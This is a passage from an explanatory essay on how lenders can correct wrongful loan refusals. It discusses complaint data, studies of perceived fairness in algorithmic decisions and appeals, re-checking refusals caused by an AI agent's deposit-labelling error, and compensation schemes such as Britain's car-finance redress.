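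The bureau is right that these written accounts can't show which bank is worst, since angry customers choose to write them, but they can help reveal patterns. A category such as "application denied" wouldn't reveal the courier's problem, but fifty people writing that a lender ignored their app income would. The National Consumer Law Center used the database to find that complaints about closed bank accounts had more than doubled since 2017, and it expects the change to limit such work. Researchers outside government will now depend more on lenders' own records, which lenders rarely publish.

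### Feeling heard and being put right

A lender can also ask people whether its process seems fair. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) showed 267 people a story in which a bank's algorithm refuses a loan to someone called Kim. The researchers varied whether Kim got an explanation, whether a bank employee checked cases where the algorithm had low confidence, and whether Kim could contest the refusal. Kim could either send new information to the same system or ask a different person to decide again from the same file.

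Explanations made the information Kim received seem fairer, and a chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. The study found no evidence that human oversight did either, and oversight may have made the process seem less consistent and more biased. Even when Kim had the option to appeal, participants could rate Kim's say and influence as low. They were judging someone else's refusal, and no appeal took place.

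Later results are more favourable to human involvement. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked 223 people about a city's search for illegal holiday rentals. Participants saw a person working with AI as more capable and more benevolent than AI alone, and those who thought the decision-maker was capable and honest rated the process as fairer. The task wasn't lending, so the two experiments don't contradict each other.

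The clearest evidence that people value appeals for more than correcting errors comes from hiring. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, had 1,919 US job seekers choose between pairs of hiring systems that wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. Offering human re-review after a rejection raised the chance that someone chose a system by about 16 percentage points. This increase hardly changed with the error rate, although it should have been larger for systems that made more mistakes if people wanted appeals only to fix them. The job seekers weren't told how well the appeals worked, so they may have assumed that all of them worked equally well.

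A lender therefore can't use satisfaction scores to measure the share of mistakes it corrects. A friendly reviewer who listens to the courier but upholds the wrong refusal could score well, while a program that reverses it overnight without talking to the courier could score badly. Feeling heard still matters, especially to someone who was correctly refused and wants to know that a person considered their case. The lender should survey people who lost their appeals separately from those who won, because winning makes almost any process look fair.

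### Correcting mistakes for people who never complained

In the invented example, 480 wrongly refused people remain after the appeals. The lender can correct many of these refusals by reopening every one caused by an error that an appeal has exposed. Suppose misread app deposits caused 300 of the 500 wrong refusals, including 12 of the 20 reversed on appeal. If the lender reopens and corrects the other 288, the total corrected rises from 20 to 308, or from 4% to 62% of wrong refusals, without anyone else having to appeal.

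The search begins with a precise description of the error, such as "deposits from this app that the agent labelled as transfers between 3 March and 9 June". This description might match 1,100 refusals in the lender's saved deposit lists. The lender then adds the missing income and reapplies the 40% limit. It should do this with ordinary software, because the same agent could repeat its mistake. The recalculation might show that 800 of the refusals still stand for other reasons and 300 do not. A person should check a sample of both groups and some files outside the search, in case the agent made the same mistake with a second app.

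The remedy is harder to settle for a refused loan than for a wrong fee, because the lender took no money from the applicant. Suppose the courier borrowed $15,000 elsewhere for five years at 14% instead of the 9% this lender would have charged. The courier would pay about $38 more a month, or $2,260 in all. The lender can offer to refinance the loan at 9% and pay the difference for the months already gone. It could follow the standard of the British ombudsman, whose awards reflect the consumer's actual loss, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26*. Someone who never found another loan may have lost work instead, which is harder to prove, so a fixed minimum payment with the option to claim more would be fairer than requiring proof from everyone.

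How the lender contacts people matters as much as the amount it pays. If it sends 288 letters inviting claims and 10% reply, it compensates about 29 people. If it sends the minimum payment automatically, it reaches nearly everyone with a current address. It shouldn't open loans automatically, though, because applicants' finances may have changed and they may no longer want to borrow.

Lenders have reasons to avoid looking for wrong decisions. A search takes staff time, though only a modest amount if the lender has kept its records, and a letter admitting a mistake may invite lawsuits. The risk of lawsuits makes it unlikely that every lender will search voluntarily. Regulators can require a search, as the CFPB in effect did when it made Wells Fargo compensate people for frozen accounts.

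Britain is trying this on a large scale with car finance, where lenders paid commission to the brokers who arranged the loans. In *Car finance claims* (2024), the regulator, the FCA, tells borrowers that they may be owed compensation and what to expect from its scheme. The Financial Ombudsman Service reports that its new commission cases fell from 14,400 in one quarter to 400 in the same quarter a year later, after the FCA paused the handling of individual complaints and announced its plans. A scheme spares thousands of people from having to argue their cases separately, but it can delay those who had already complained. In mid-2026 the ombudsman still couldn't move many of its commission cases forward until legal challenges were settled.
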